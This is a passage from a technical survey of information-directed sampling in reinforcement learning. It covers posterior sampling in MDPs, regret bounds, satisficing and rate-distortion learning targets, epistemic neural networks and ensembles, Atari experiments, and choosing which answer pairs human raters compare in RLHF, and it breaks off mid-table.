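In a bandit, an action does not change what the agent can do next. But a robot that turns left at a junction has different options at its next step than if it had turned right. In problems like this, the loss from an action and the information that makes it worth taking may both come many steps later, and IDS has to account for both delays.

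### Markov decision processes and posterior sampling

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, the agent returns to a starting state every H steps. A policy gives an action for each state at each step.

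The value V*(s) is the expected total reward from state s to the end of the episode under the best policy. Q*(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally:

Q*(s, a) = expected reward + Σ P(s′|s, a) V*(s′), where V*(s) = max over a of Q*(s, a).

If an agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, it can solve these equations backwards from the last step. Otherwise it has to learn, and its regret in an episode is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy it used.

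Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) is Thompson sampling applied to whole environments. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an MDP from its posterior and computes the best policy for it. It follows that policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior. The agent keeps the same draw for the whole episode because some discoveries take many steps. If it drew a new MDP at every step, it might head for one end of a building and turn back halfway.

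PSRL has the same limit as Thompson sampling in a bandit. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mail robot that has to deliver packages in a new building but does not know which office is the right one. Under PSRL, the robot tries an untested office in each episode. It never reads the building directory, because reading it is not part of the best route in any possible world.

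Suppose there are 20 offices, all equally likely to be the right one, and each failed delivery adds 1 to the regret. PSRL fails 9.5 times on average, while a robot that reads the directory first fails once. Trying an office has an expected regret of 0.95 and an information gain of 0.20 nats, for an information ratio of 4.5. Reading the directory has a regret of 1 and a gain of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, for a ratio of 0.33. An IDS agent that compared whole episodes this way would read the directory.

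### Contexts that the agent does not influence

Contextual bandits lie between bandits and MDPs. The agent sees a context before each choice, but its actions have no effect on which context comes next. The version of IDS that minimises a separate ratio for each context can explore too little or too much, as the earlier two-context examples showed. *Contextual Information-Directed Sampling* calls this version conditional IDS and compares it with a contextual version, which minimises

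(expected regret, averaged over contexts)² / (information gain about the optimal policy, averaged over contexts).

The optimal policy here lists the best action for every context. The agent therefore counts information as gained even if it is useless now, as long as it will help when another context arrives. Both averages weight each context by how often the agent acts in it.

In an earlier example, context 2 has an action with no regret and another, with a regret of 1, that reveals what to do in context 1. Suppose context 1 has ten actions, one of which is right, and each wrong one has a regret of 1. In context 2, a conditional agent always takes the action with no regret, since its ratio is zero, and so it makes 4.5 mistakes on average in context 1.

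For a contextual agent, let q be the probability of taking the revealing action when context 2 arrives. Trying an action in context 1 has an expected regret of 0.9 and a gain of 0.325 nats, and the revealing action has a gain of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Since the contexts are equally common, the ratio is

(0.9 + q)² / [2(0.325 + 2.303q)].

This is 1.25 when q is 0 and falls to a minimum of 0.66 when q is about 0.62. The agent accepts a single regret of 1, usually early, to avoid most of the mistakes in context 1.

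The paper proves that with noisy rewards and k arms, the regret of conditional IDS over n rounds can be at least √(n(k − 3))/16. The regret bound for contextual IDS grows like n^(2/3) but depends only logarithmically on k. If we ignore constants, contextual IDS is better when k exceeds the cube root of n, which is 100 arms for a million rounds.

The contextual version is harder to compute and requires the agent to know how often each context occurs. In an MDP, that frequency depends on the agent's actions, which determine the states it visits.

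### Counting delayed losses and delayed information

Lu and colleagues extend IDS to general environments by changing both parts of the ratio. In place of one-step regret, they use the shortfall

V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

which is the reward the agent loses by taking action a now, assuming that it acts optimally afterwards. The expected shortfalls over all the steps add up exactly to the regret, so the agent can assign each loss to the action that caused it.

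In place of the information in the next observation, they count what the agent learns over the next τ steps, divided by τ. The information concerns a learning target, which the designer chooses. The τ-step information ratio is then

(expected shortfall)² / (information gained about the target over τ steps / τ).

The central bound keeps its form:

Regret ≤ √(average ratio × information in the target × T) + regret of the target policy.

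The target policy is the policy the agent would follow if it knew the learning target. Its regret is zero if the target is the best policy. The second term allows for targets that are easier to learn but leave the agent with a slightly worse policy.

The paper uses a chain of states to show why the agent has to look several steps ahead. At each state, the agent can take a known reward and leave, or move on. The chain ends with a final reward, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is the only thing the agent does not know. Moving on yields no information until the last step, so the one-step ratio is infinite at every earlier state. If the chain requires 19 moves and the agent picks each action at random, it needs about half a million episodes on average to reach the end once.

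The τ-step ratio is hard to minimise directly, because the information gained over τ steps depends on actions the agent has not yet chosen. Lu and colleagues therefore propose value-IDS, in which the agent computes the information gain as if it were about to observe Q*(s, a), possibly with noise. This imaginary observation summarises everything that could follow from the action, so the agent can still decide one step at a time.

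Suppose leaving the chain always gives a reward of 0.8. At every state except the last before the end, moving on has no shortfall, because the agent can still leave later and get 0.8. The ratio for moving on is therefore zero, so the agent moves on. At the last state, leaving loses 0.2 if the final reward is 1, so its expected shortfall is 0.1. Moving on loses 0.8 if the final reward is 0, so its expected shortfall is 0.4. Leaving yields no information, so the formula for a known standard applies, and the agent moves on with probability 0.1/(0.4 − 0.1), or one third.

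The agent therefore sees the final reward after three episodes on average, however long the chain is, with a total expected regret of 0.6. PSRL does slightly better here because half the time it samples a final reward of 1 and goes to the end of the chain. It therefore takes two episodes on average, with an expected regret of 0.5. For any known rewards below 1, the paper bounds the regret of value-IDS on a chain with episodes of τ steps by ½√(τT/2), where T is the total number of steps. With τ = 20 and 1,000 episodes, T is 20,000 and the bound is about 224.

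Lu and colleagues proved this bound only for the chain, and they call the general analysis of value-IDS an open research area. *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* notes that rules of this kind, which minimise a separate ratio at each state, have no general regret guarantee. It cites the contextual bandit results as evidence of these rules' limits.

### What the simulations found

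Lu and colleagues tested variance-based versions of value-IDS with small neural networks in place of an exact posterior. Each test is deliberately simple and isolates one ability.

The first is DeepSea, a family of problems in which an agent without a plan for exploring needs more than 2^N episodes on average, where N is the size of the problem. IDS and Thompson sampling both needed far fewer. The result is mainly a check that an agent applying its rule one step at a time can still carry out a long plan.

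The two methods differed when the agent could take an action that revealed the answer. In one test, only one of N arms pays, and an extra arm pays nothing but shows which one does. Thompson sampling never played the extra arm. Neither did a version of IDS that counted only information from the reward, because the extra arm's reward is always zero and so gives no information. A second version of IDS, which also counted information from the rest of the observation, played the extra arm and then the right one. The same thing happened in a chain where the agent had to walk to the end to see the answer. The number of episodes the second version of IDS needed hardly grew with the length of the chain.

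Predicting more than the reward also helped the agent retain information. In another test, each action produced several yes-or-no observations that depended on the same unknown weights, and only one of them was the reward. An agent that used more of the observations learned faster, but its speed did not increase in proportion to the number it used.

In the tests, the agent also ignored information that was useful only elsewhere, as it did in the two-context example. If the agent is certain that some action is optimal in its current state, that action has no shortfall and a ratio of zero, so the agent always takes it. In a modified chain, exactly one exit gives a reward, and reaching the end state reveals which one but never gives a reward itself. The IDS agent walked to the last exit and then always left there, because moving on could not bring any reward. It had to find the right exit by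 trial and error, so its learning time grew in proportion to the length of the chain.

Lu and colleagues fixed this by adding a small constant to the squared shortfall. No action then has a ratio of zero, so an informative action can be chosen even when the agent already knows an optimal one. The fix worked with constants spanning many orders of magnitude. It has no theoretical justification yet, and Lu and colleagues leave a principled remedy to later work.

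### Choosing what to learn

The regret bound shows that a good learning target should take little information to identify, and the policy based on it should have little regret. The best policy has no regret but may take a lot of information to find. Learning the whole environment takes at least as much information, some of which may be irrelevant to the agent's decisions, though information gain about it is often easier to compute. A third option is a target that is merely good enough.

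If 5,000 arms have mean rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entropy of the best arm is ln 5,000, or 8.5 nats, but hundreds of arms are within 0.1 of the best. For such problems, Russo and Van Roy proposed a satisficing target, the first arm on the list whose mean reward is within ε of the best. Its entropy is at most 1 + ln(1/p) nats, where p is the probability that an arm is good enough, a bound that does not depend on the number of arms.

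A simplified version without noise shows the trade-off. The agent tries new arms until it finds one with a reward of at least 1 − ε, and then plays that arm for the rest of the 1,000 rounds.

| ε | Entropy of the target (nats) | Regret while searching | Regret afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 4.5 | 54.5 |
| 0.03 | 4.5 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
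| 0.20 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 99.6 | 102.0 |

Thompson sampling has a regret of about 450 in the same problem. Even after it has found an arm with a reward of 0.99, one of the thousands of untried arms is very likely to be better, so Thompson sampling tries a new arm in most rounds.

Lu and colleagues simulated 5,000 such arms over 1,000 rounds with a satisficing form of Thompson sampling. As ε rose from zero, its regret also fell quickly and then climbed again. They give a regret bound that does not depend on the number of arms. For ε = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 4,600, while the ordinary entropy bound is about 14,600, which is more than the largest possible regret of 10,000.

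Satisficing does not always help. If one arm gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, no other arm is good enough, and the agent has to search for the best one. The best ε also depends on how long the agent will run, since a small loss per round matters more over a million rounds than over a thousand.

Rate-distortion theory offers a more general way to set the target. In communication, it gives the least information a sender must transmit for the receiver to reconstruct a message within a given average error. For a learning agent, the unknown environment replaces the message and regret replaces the error, so the theory gives the least information the agent needs to keep its regret per round below a chosen level.

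Suppose one of 1,000 arms pays 1 and the rest pay 0.99, and all are equally likely to be the best. A target that names the wrong arm with probability D has a regret of 0.01D per round. The standard formula for K equally likely possibilities gives the information it requires:

ln K − H(D) − D ln(K − 1),

where H(D) is the entropy of an event with probability D. If the target must always be right, the agent needs 6.9 nats. If it may be wrong half the time, the agent needs only 2.8 nats and loses 0.005 per round. An arm picked blindly requires no information and loses just under 0.01 per round. With noisy rewards, telling the arms apart would take a very long time, so a designer might well prefer the last option.

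Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) developed methods that use this theory to choose the target, so the designer does not have to pick ε by hand. Lu and colleagues say that work covers only very simple bandits, and they suggest also letting the target change as the agent learns.

### Regret bounds for whole episodes

In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, the agent avoids the problem of delayed information by choosing a whole policy at the start of each episode. The ratio for a policy is its squared expected regret over the episode, divided by the information the episode is expected to give about the learning target. The ratio therefore includes information gained at any step of the episode.

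The paper first takes the whole environment as the target. It considers tabular MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions and no assumed relation between them. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and L the number of episodes. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, but the transition probabilities are unknown and may differ from step to step. The prior must treat different steps as independent.

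The information ratio of IDS is at most 2SAH³. As in a bandit, the proof works by bounding the ratio of Thompson sampling, here PSRL. The total information is at most 2S²AH ln(SLH). This limit is large because there are SAH combinations of state, action and step, each with its own probabilities for S possible next states. The resulting regret is of order

√(S³A²H⁴L),

apart from a logarithm. This was the first bound for IDS in MDPs to hold without assuming a particular form of prior, such as a Dirichlet distribution. It is very loose in practice. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 16 million episodes have passed.

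Most of what the agent learns about individual transition probabilities does little to identify the best policy. The paper therefore also considers a simpler surrogate environment as the learning target, based on the groups of similar environments that Dong and Van Roy used for bandits. If the best policy for one environment loses at most ε of its value in any other environment in the group, identifying the group takes at most SAH ln(4H²/ε) nats. This reduces the information needed by a factor of S and gives regret of order √(S²A²H⁴L).

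A surrogate is essential when there are very many states. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. The paper's bound for this case is of order dH²√L and doesn't depend on the number of states.

The surrogate bounds for IDS, including the one for linear MDPs, are in doubt as originally stated. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, note that later work by Moradipari and colleagues found and corrected an error in the proof behind the kind of surrogate construction these bounds use. Goo and Hong do not count the original rate for posterior sampling as established. The bound for learning the whole environment does not use this construction.

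### An additive version that a planner can solve

Minimising the ratio over whole policies is rarely feasible. A mix of two policies is still enough to minimise it, but with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, those two must be chosen from 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. Liu and colleagues note that computational work on IDS has not gone beyond bandits and fairly small MDPs.

The additive version mentioned earlier, in which the agent maximises expected reward plus λ times information gain, is much easier to compute. When the target is the whole environment, the information from an episode is a sum over its steps. The agent can therefore add a bonus to the reward of each state and action:

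new reward = reward + λ × average divergence of the possible transition probabilities from their mean.

It then plans as if the posterior mean of the transition probabilities were their true values. The resulting problem is an ordinary MDP without unknowns, which dynamic programming can solve.

For example, suppose an action leads to a particular state with a probability of either 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The mean probability is 1/2, and each possibility diverges from it by 0.13 nats, so the bonus is 0.13λ. As the agent learns which probability is right, the bonus shrinks towards zero. The planner also handles delayed information, because a bonus at a distant state raises the value of every path that leads there.

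With the right λ, the additive version's regret bound is only about 22% higher than the ratio's. But the paper's recommended λ is H√(L/(S ln(SLH))), which is about 375 for the small example over a million episodes. At that value, the agent would give up an episode's maximum reward of 5 to gain 0.013 nats of information. Good performance in shorter runs would probably require a much smaller λ.

### Comparison with posterior sampling

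Theory for posterior sampling is more advanced than theory for IDS. Goo and Hong proved that unmodified PSRL has regret of order √(SAH³L), plus a term that grows only logarithmically with L. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term matches the best rate any algorithm can guarantee for every prior. The result holds for any prior, even one that links the rewards and transitions of different states and steps. Earlier bounds for PSRL were either higher or required a specially structured prior.

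The last column of the table uses the example with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Rule and learning target | Order of the regret bound | Multiple of the best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDS, whole environment | √(S³A²H⁴L) | 32 |
| IDS, surrogate environment (proof in doubt) | √(S²A²H⁴L) | 10 |
| PSRL | √(SAH³L) | 1 |

The proof for PSRL relies on the MDP the agent draws having the same distribution as the true one, given the data so far. Their best possible values are therefore equal on average, so the expected regret is how much better the agent's policy does, on average, in the drawn MDP than in the true one. Goo and Hong bound this difference by comparing both MDPs with the transition frequencies observed so far. The argument does not apply to IDS, because an IDS agent does not choose its policy by drawing an MDP.

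Goo and Hong also identify a weakness in the information-theoretic approach. It bounds the information ratio and the entropy of the target separately, but a prior that makes one of them large may make the other small. Multiplying the two worst cases can therefore give a much higher bound than any single prior would.

The table does not show that PSRL performs better than IDS, because the IDS bounds are derived from PSRL's information ratio. They therefore cannot reflect any advantage from actions that PSRL never takes, such as reading the directory in the mail-robot example. *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* left open whether some version of IDS can achieve a bound of √(SAH³L).

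*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) applies the additive form of IDS to MDPs where the agent learns from human feedback. Its bound is of order √(H³T ln K), where T is the number of episodes and K is the number of groups of similar environments. This bound also counts information about a surrogate environment, so it holds only if the paper's construction avoids the error found in the earlier paper's construction.

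## How can a neural network supply the epistemic uncertainty?

IDS needs a posterior, or at least samples from one. When the inputs are images or text, agents usually estimate rewards with a neural network, and exact Bayesian updating of its weights takes far too much computation. An ordinary network also gives only one prediction for each input. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each label a probability of 1/2 because people disagree about the drawing, or because it has seen too few drawings like it. More data would help only in the second case.

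Learning the whole distribution of outcomes does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In distributional reinforcement learning, a network predicts the distribution of the return (the total future reward), not just its mean. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the learned distribution gives each outcome a probability of one half, however many tosses there have been. The posterior for the coin's bias, however, narrows with more tosses, which shows how much is left to learn. Starting from a uniform prior, its standard deviation is 0.14 after ten tosses and 0.016 after a thousand.

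Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, is a popular source of uncertainty estimates, but it has a similar fault. The same paper proves that copying every data point many times leaves the spread of dropout's predictions unchanged, so it gives an agent the same uncertainty estimate after a thousand identical observations as after one.

### Ensembles and random priors

An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights and often train on different random versions of the data. Each network represents one possible world, and the disagreement among the networks reflects epistemic uncertainty. The agent can use the networks in place of posterior draws in the sampling method described earlier.

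However, a plain ensemble has no proper prior. If the agent has seen only rewards of zero, all the networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, even for actions it has never tried. The estimated regret and information gain are then both zero, so the agent has no reason to explore.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* fixes this by giving each network its own random starting beliefs:

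1. Draw a random function p, usually an untrained network, and never change it.
2. Make a noisy copy of the data.
3. Train a second network f so that the sum f + p fits the noisy copy.

Where there are plenty of data, training makes f cancel the differences between the priors. Elsewhere the differences remain, so the ensemble members disagree.

A problem with a single unknown number shows why this works. Suppose its prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent observes it once, as y, with a noise variance of 1. Each ensemble member draws p from the prior and a noisy copy y′ of the observation, then picks f to minimise

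(y′ − p − f)² + f².

The solution is f = (y′ − p)/2, so the member's estimate is p + f = (y′ + p)/2. Across members, these estimates have mean y/2 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the same as the Bayesian posterior. Without p, the variance would be only 1/4, and it would be zero before any data arrived. The paper proves that the match holds for all linear models with normal priors and noise, but the method is only an approximation for neural networks.

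*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested ensembles with and without random priors on DeepSea, the family of exploration problems described earlier. The ensemble without priors did about as well as a single network, while the ensemble with priors consistently solved large versions of the problem.

### Many samples from one network

Larger ensembles take more computation, so most have had no more than a few dozen members. Thompson sampling can work with a small ensemble, but IDS needs many different draws to estimate information gain. With ten networks and 100 actions, at least 90 of the actions are not the best in any network. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they come from the same ten networks.

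Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, therefore replace the ensemble with a hypermodel, which turns a random index z into the weights of a network. Every z gives a different network, so the agent can draw as many as it likes. In a linear hypermodel,

weights = a + Bz,

where a holds the average weights and the matrix B determines how they vary together. For a network with a million weights and an index of ten numbers, a and B contain 11 million numbers, slightly more than an ensemble of ten. Representing every possible correlation between the weights would take an index of a million numbers and a matrix with a trillion entries.

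In the paper's bandit experiments, some hypermodels produced behaviour that would otherwise have required an ensemble of hundreds or thousands of members. Variance-based IDS with a neural-network hypermodel performed substantially better than Thompson sampling.

An epistemic neural network is more general still. Its output f(x, z) depends on the input x and a random index z, but z doesn't have to select a set of weights. How much the output varies with z expresses the epistemic uncertainty at x. An ensemble is a special case in which z picks a member. Another case is the epinet, a small network added to an ordinary one:

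f(x, z) = base(x) + learned(features of x, z) + prior(features of x, z).

The features are typically the last hidden layer of the base network, and the prior part is again random and fixed. Training the epinet does not change the features. The large base network runs once per input, and only the small epinet runs again for each new z. This suits IDS, which needs many samples per decision.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* compared an ensemble of 100 image classifiers to a single classifier with an epinet added, using ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The classifier with the epinet made much better joint predictions (explained in the next examples) and had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's classifiers combined. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds 100 pairs of small networks, each with one prior network and one trained network, on top of a language model with about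 nine billion parameters.

### Why joint predictions matter

Suppose arm 1 pays 0 or 1 at random each time, like a fair coin. Arm 2 pays the same amount every time, and the agent thinks 0 and 1 equally likely. For a single play, the right prediction for either arm is a 1/2 chance of a reward. For two plays of the same arm, the predictions differ:

| Rewards from two plays | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
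| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A marginal prediction covers one outcome, while a joint prediction covers several outcomes together. Suppose arm 1 returns a reward of 1 or 0 by a fair coin flip, and arm 2 either always returns 1 or always returns 0, with equal probability. Both arms have an expected regret of 0.25, but one play of arm 2 gives ln 2 (0.69) nats of information about which arm is best, and arm 1 gives none, so IDS plays arm 2 immediately. An agent with only marginal predictions cannot tell the arms apart, because each has a 50% chance of returning 1 on any single play. The example comes from *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, which allows any number of fair-coin arms. With 99 of them, an agent picking at random would take 100 rounds on average to find arm 2.

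The agent also needs joint predictions across *different* actions. Suppose each of two ads has a click rate of either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. If the two rates always match, the ads are equally good and neither choice incurs regret. If the rates are always opposite, each ad has an expected regret of 0.3, and showing either one gives 0.19 nats of information about which is better. Each rate has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases, so predictions for one ad at a time cannot distinguish them. Joint predictions can, because if the site shows each ad once, the chance that both get a click is 0.34 when the rates match and 0.16 when they are opposite.

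*Epistemic Neural Networks* proves that a network with a small error in its marginal predictions can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small enough error in its joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* used several kinds of network for Thompson sampling in a simulated bandit with 1,000 actions, over 50,000 rounds. Performance in the bandit had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of the networks' joint predictions on a separate test, and −0.01 with the quality of their marginal predictions.

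### IDS on Atari games

*Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, 2018) presents an early practical version of IDS. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last few frames of a video game as input and estimates the discounted return of each joystick action. The agent has ten output heads that share image-processing layers and act as an ensemble. For each action a, μ(a) is the mean of the heads' estimates and σ(a) is their standard deviation.

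The agent uses Kirschner and Krause's frequentist rule for bandits, with μ(a) ± λσ(a) as the confidence interval for each action. It takes the single action with the smallest Δ⁺(a)²/I(a), where Δ⁺(a) is again the highest upper limit minus the lower limit of a, and

I(a) = ln(1 + σ(a)²/ρ(a)²).

The experiments used λ = 0.1. The noise variance ρ² comes from another head, which learns the distribution of returns with a method called C51. The agent divides each action's return variance by the average over all actions, so that the scale of a game's rewards does not determine how much the agent explores.

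Noise can vary between actions even in a game without chance, because the network learns partly from its own estimates of later returns, and those change as the agent's policy changes.

In this example, the ensemble's estimated return is slightly higher for firing, but its estimate for jumping is more uncertain. The unequal case assumes that returns after jumping have seven times the variance of returns after firing.

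| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Δ⁺ | Ratio with equal noise | Ratio with unequal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5.05 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Jump | 5.00 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.088 |

With equal noise, the agent jumps to learn more. With unequal noise, a jump is less informative, so the agent fires.

Nikolov and colleagues trained their agents on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The table gives scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. DQN-IDS assumes the noise is the same for every action, while C51-IDS estimates it for each action.

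| Agent | How it explores | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Random actions | 232% | 79% |
| Bootstrapped DQN | Thompson sampling with an ensemble | 553% | 139% |
| DQN-IDS | IDS with equal noise | 757% | 187% |
| C51 | Random actions | 721% | 178% |
| IQN | Risk-sensitive policy | 1,048% | 218% |
| C51-IDS | IDS with estimated noise | 1,058% | 253% |

DQN-IDS has the same network design as Bootstrapped DQN, and it scored higher in 45 games and lower in nine. This suggests that IDS explored better than Thompson sampling, but the agents also used different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights in training), which may explain some of the difference in scores.

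The difference between DQN-IDS and C51-IDS is better evidence that estimating the noise helped. The extra head did not train the shared layers, so it could not have given C51-IDS better image features. Against IQN, a strong distributional method at the time, C51-IDS won 27 games and lost 24. A few games with huge scores dominate the means, such as Demon Attack, where DQN-IDS scored about 72 times the human level.

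Each result is the best evaluation score during training, and the IDS agents' results are averaged over only three runs. Both IDS agents scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Their ensemble had no random prior functions, which may be one reason. Later agents have scored far higher on Atari, so these results are now useful mainly for comparing exploration rules.

### Does the Atari agent seek information about the best action?

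I(a) measures information about action a's own value, not about which action is best. In the two-ad example, each ad has the same mean and standard deviation whether the rates match or are opposite. The formula therefore gives the same regret and information gain in both cases, even though there is nothing useful to learn when the rates match.

The formula also undervalues revealing actions. In the earlier example with eight ordinary actions, action 0 identifies the winner even when its reward is at most 1/100. But that reward hardly varies, so with ρ² = 1 the formula gives action 0 a gain of less than 0.00001, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary action, and the agent would start by guessing among the ordinary actions.

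The resulting rule is close to optimism. If the noise is equal across actions and large compared with σ, I(a) is about σ(a)²/ρ². The agent then picks the action whose mean is the fewest standard deviations below the highest upper limit. With normal beliefs, this is the action whose value is most likely to exceed that limit. Lu and colleagues also criticise the design for not making full use of the information-seeking that IDS allows.

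Their own agents compute how each action's value changes depending on which action is best, and the IDS and Thompson sampling agents use the same kind of ensemble. In a neural version of the search for one special component among 128, IDS again tested half the candidates at a time and had much lower regret than Thompson sampling. Its learning time grew with the logarithm of the number of components. The fact that only one component mattered was built into the networks, so the test shows that IDS can exploit a good uncertainty estimate but doesn't show that a network will learn one by itself.

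### What a poor estimate does to IDS

The earlier problem with one known arm (mean 0.5) and one unknown arm shows how sensitive IDS is to the spread of the estimates. Suppose the unknown arm again has a 1/4 chance of being better, and a network gets the arm's average of 0.375 right but overstates or understates how far the possible values lie from it.

| Spread compared with the correct one | Possible means of the unknown arm | Probability that IDS plays it |
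|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.94 or 0.19 | 0.875 |
| Correct | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0.56 or 0.31 | 0.125 |
| One third | 0.5 or 0.33 | 0 |

If the spread is one third of the correct size, the unknown arm never looks better than the known one, so the agent stops trying it and never corrects the mistake, as with a badly wrong prior. Too large a spread causes extra exploration, but this fades if the spread shrinks as data arrive. With dropout, the spread may not shrink, and the agent could keep exploring indefinitely.

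Underestimating the noise can also inflate the information gain. If σ² is 0.04 and the network estimates ρ² as 0.001, the Atari formula gives a gain of 3.7, compared with 0.04 at a normal noise level of 1. An agent could keep choosing an action just because it appears to have almost no noise. Nikolov and colleagues prevented this by keeping ρ² at or above 0.25, which limits the gain in this example to 0.15.

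### Newer uses of epistemic uncertainty

Reliable uncertainty estimates are still hard to get. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods performed inconsistently and traced the inconsistency to three problems.

One problem is that uncertainty can vanish where there is no data. In a simple curve-fitting test, both an ensemble of ten networks and an epistemic neural network with an ordinary random network as its prior had too little uncertainty in the gaps between groups of data points. The paper instead builds the prior from random cosine waves, whose length scale controls how quickly uncertainty grows away from the data. This kept uncertainty high in the gaps.

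Another problem arises when the agent learns the value of a state from its estimate for the next one. If g is the fixed prior function and γ the discount factor, the trainable network has to fit

reward + γg(next state and action) − g(current state and action).

If the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the prior g is −1 at the current step and 2 at the next, the network learns from an apparent reward of 2.98. The prior therefore adds noise to the value estimate. The paper's algorithm, DEVOTE, avoids this by using separate networks to learn the value of rewards and the value of uncertainty.

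The third problem is that a network can lose its ability to adapt as its target keeps changing. The target changes here because uncertainty falls wherever the agent has been. DEVOTE therefore periodically moves some of the weights partway back towards random values. It acts optimistically by maximising the estimated return plus a multiple of the uncertainty the agent can reach. On difficult continuous-control tasks, such as controlling simulated robots, it found more new states and earned higher returns than strong exploration methods.

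Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, use epistemic uncertainty to decide how far to trust the estimated reward. The agent plans with

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E,

where E is the epistemic uncertainty about an action's reward and next state, and P is E divided by its largest possible value. Suppose E is 0.8 and can be at most 1. If the estimated reward is wrong by 0.5, this formula passes on an error of only 0.1, whereas adding E to the reward as a bonus would pass on the full 0.5.

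EUBRL's strong guarantees apply to MDPs with finitely many states and actions, not to neural networks. With S states, A actions and discount factor γ, its regret over T steps is of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less in long runs. This matches the best possible rate once T reaches about S³A/(1 − γ), which is 200,000 steps for ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99. The proved regret bound for IDS in episodic MDPs grows faster with S and A.

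*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) comes closer to IDS by adding a multiple of expected information gain to the reward. The paper proves that this bonus falls to zero as the agent learns how the environment works, whereas a bonus for prediction errors may never do so because random events remain unpredictable. In the paper's experiments, an agent that planned ahead with the information bonus did substantially better than other methods when rewards were rare.

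This is the additive form of IDS with the whole environment as the learning target, so it also has the weakness of valuing irrelevant information. Like the additive form, EUBRL and DEVOTE consider the value of uncertainty many steps ahead when choosing the current action, but they don't measure information about the best action either.

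## Does it help language models learn from human preferences?

Developers often train language models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

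The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards R₁ and R₂, a rater prefers the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Collecting human preferences is expensive, so choosing which two answers to show a rater is an exploration problem. In standard practice, the language model randomly samples two answers. An agent can instead generate several and show the rater the pair whose comparison should be most informative.

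### Which comparisons are informative

Suppose a reward model uses an ensemble, and for each of two pairs of answers its average prediction is a 50% chance that a rater will prefer the first answer. For one pair, every member of the ensemble predicts 50%, because raters' tastes differ, so a rater's choice gives no information about which members are right. For the other pair, half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, so a rater's choice gives 0.37 nats of information about which members are right.

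The variance of the predicted choice across the ensemble reflects this difference, at 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. As in variance-based IDS, the information gain is at least twice the variance. This information is about which ensemble member is right, so the learning target is the whole reward function rather than the best answer.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, uses this variance to choose which answers raters compare. For each prompt, a Gemma language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The 100 members of the ensemble described earlier predict the rater's choice for each pair, and the agent shows the rater the pair whose predictions vary most.

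One of the paper's prompts is to classify a remark about water in food as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would show which reading the rater prefers.

### Separating online training from exploration

The paper compares four ways of training the same language model:

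| Method | Model that writes the answers | Pair the rater sees | Training schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model | Two random answers | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Two random answers | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
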